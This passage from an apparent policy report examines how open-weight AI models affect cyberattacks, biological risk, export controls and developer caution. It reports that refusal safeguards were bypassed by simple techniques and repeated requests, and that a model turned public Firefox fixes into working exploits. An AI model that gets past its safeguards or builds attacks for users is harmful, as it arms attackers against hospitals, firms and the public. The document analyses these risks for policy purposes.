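The clearest account so far of actual attacks is NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the November 2026 post that reported the marked rise since September. According to Martin, the NCSC said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and letting them work on a larger scale at lower cost. It attributed this largely to the wide availability of attack programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Security testers originally built these programs to find weaknesses for their clients. Each program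 directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in, and the model chooses what to try next.

The program that attracted the most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. These programs search more thoroughly than people working by hand, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though later versions may be stealthier.

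The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness being exploited. It said that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Similarly, Martin notes that when developers' own models broke into real systems during tests in the summer, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

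Open-weight models probably did more to increase the number of attacks than to expand what attackers could do. The rise began in September, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which suggests a link. But the NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, and Martin's report gives no breakdown. Without open-weight models, some attackers would have bought resold access to closed ones. They would have paid more, and the developer could have detected them and closed the accounts. Capable attackers use closed models too. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

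An experiment suggests that open-weight models could soon make a larger difference. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, it often publishes the new code before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six recent Firefox releases. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks for all six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a malicious web page. Expert hackers could already build such attacks, but a person with $1,000 and little expertise generally couldn't.

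This was a test by researchers, not an attack by criminals. Even so, it is fairly clear that software makers need to defend against such attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Safeguards and biological risk

A hosted model can have several layers of protection. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three for GLM-5.3: software that screens requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training that teaches the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave out the other two.

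Refusal training is weak protection by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. At a 64% success rate, three independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers got similar results with other open-weight models. AISI got DeepSeek V4 Pro to do tasks it had refused by repeating the request a few times, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint UK and US tests.

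The open weights matter here because anyone can test a bypass in private and then use it indefinitely. Anthropic could repair the safeguards on Fable 5 within weeks of the June order. Z.ai can fix its hosted service and its next model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

The evidence on biological risk comes from tests, not attacks. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. That version was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. By that measure, publication added little risk. But if each new release is judged against the last one, many small increases can add up to a large one.

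Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before they publish. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered biological material out of a small model's training data. The model kept its other abilities, and further training on hundreds of millions of words of the removed material didn't fully restore the knowledge. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a request, so the method protects best against people who don't know where to find the information. Nobody has shown that it works equally well for the largest models.

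A biological attack takes more than knowledge. In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI users did somewhat better on several individual steps, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It used closed models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since caught up with those, so the result roughly applies to them too, but it is out of date for the newest models of either kind.

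### Who benefits from open-weight models

A bank or hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its data never reaches a foreign company. Anthropic's customers had a model switched off in June 2026, but nobody can do that to an open-weight model run this way. Researchers can also study the weights directly, as AISI does in some of its safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's models were breaking into its systems.

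Price matters most in poorer countries. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small company in Kenya or Bangladesh might be able to afford only DeepSeek. Its government may also have little influence over whether Washington grants a licence. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper open alternative.

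A control on American models can therefore send foreign customers, most of them honest, to a Chinese model with weaker safeguards. The weaker safeguards make little difference to most of these customers, because they weren't going to ask for attack code. But the American developer loses revenue and the chance to notice the few who were. According to The Next Web, the White House's new voluntary reviews of closed models for cyber risk reportedly don't yet cover open ones. Customers are more likely to switch if closed models are strictly regulated and open ones are almost unregulated.

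Denying attackers access to the best closed models still has some value even if they switch to open-weight ones. Those are about half a year behind, and the best closed models remain much better at some tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who heads the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Papadatos's argument is the stronger one for hospitals, but a company like Hugging Face, with its own security engineers, can put a new model to work much faster.

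### Using the delay to adapt

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, a government can use the time before they do to prepare. Toner has called this period an adaptation buffer. Software makers can fix flaws in their products, hospitals can replace old computers, and health agencies can get tests and protective equipment ready, so that a leaked model can do less damage.

Project Glasswing is the best example so far of defenders using a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became widely available. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. That head start was short, and many organisations install fixes late even after a flaw is found, as they did before NotPetya.

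The NCSC's evidence also supports adaptation. In Martin's report on its annual review, the agency's chief, Richard Horne, blamed the coming rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. Fixing them helps whether the attacker uses a stolen model, an open-weight one or none. It also doesn't require checking users' nationalities or estimating how many accounts a spy has.

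But defenders need the delay that denial provides in order to adapt, and some defences take much longer than others. Installing a finished software update takes minutes, while replacing a power grid's control systems or developing a vaccine for an unfamiliar disease can take years. Pilz and colleagues note that biology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. A six-month delay could be very useful for browser security but nearly useless for a national stockpile, unless the government started building it before the dangerous model existed.

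A software export control that aims to keep a capability from a rival permanently will probably fail, however good the developer's security is. A control that gives defenders six extra months can succeed, but only if they get early access to the model and use it. For its first two weeks, the June 2026 order denied defenders that access, because it also cut off the companies that were using the models to fix their software.

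### Whether spread changed rivals' pace or caution

The race models described earlier predict that a leader may hurry when a rival catches up. The most direct evidence came in January 2025, when Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model by welcoming the competition and saying that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Six months later, OpenAI published open-weight language models for the first time since GPT-2. But companies choose release dates for many reasons, and an earlier release doesn't necessarily mean faster research or less testing.

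Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on its index have risen along a straight line since September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. This suggests that DeepSeek's success did not sharply accelerate the leading developers' progress. The index is too coarse to rule out a small effect, and it doesn't measure how much care went into each model.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment. GLM-5.3 appears to be that kind of release. Fasano and colleagues responded by publishing a warning, and Anthropic kept the safeguards on its own models.

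China offers some evidence in the other direction. Catching up seems to have made Chinese companies and officials more cautious. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time after announcing the model, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly done that. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts expected tighter rules as Chinese models approached the frontier, and the ministries published their draft controls three months later. But testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that the extra caution was limited.

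All of these were responses to models that a competitor had trained and released on purpose. A theft might provoke a stronger reaction, because the victim would also have to expect the thief to steal its next model.
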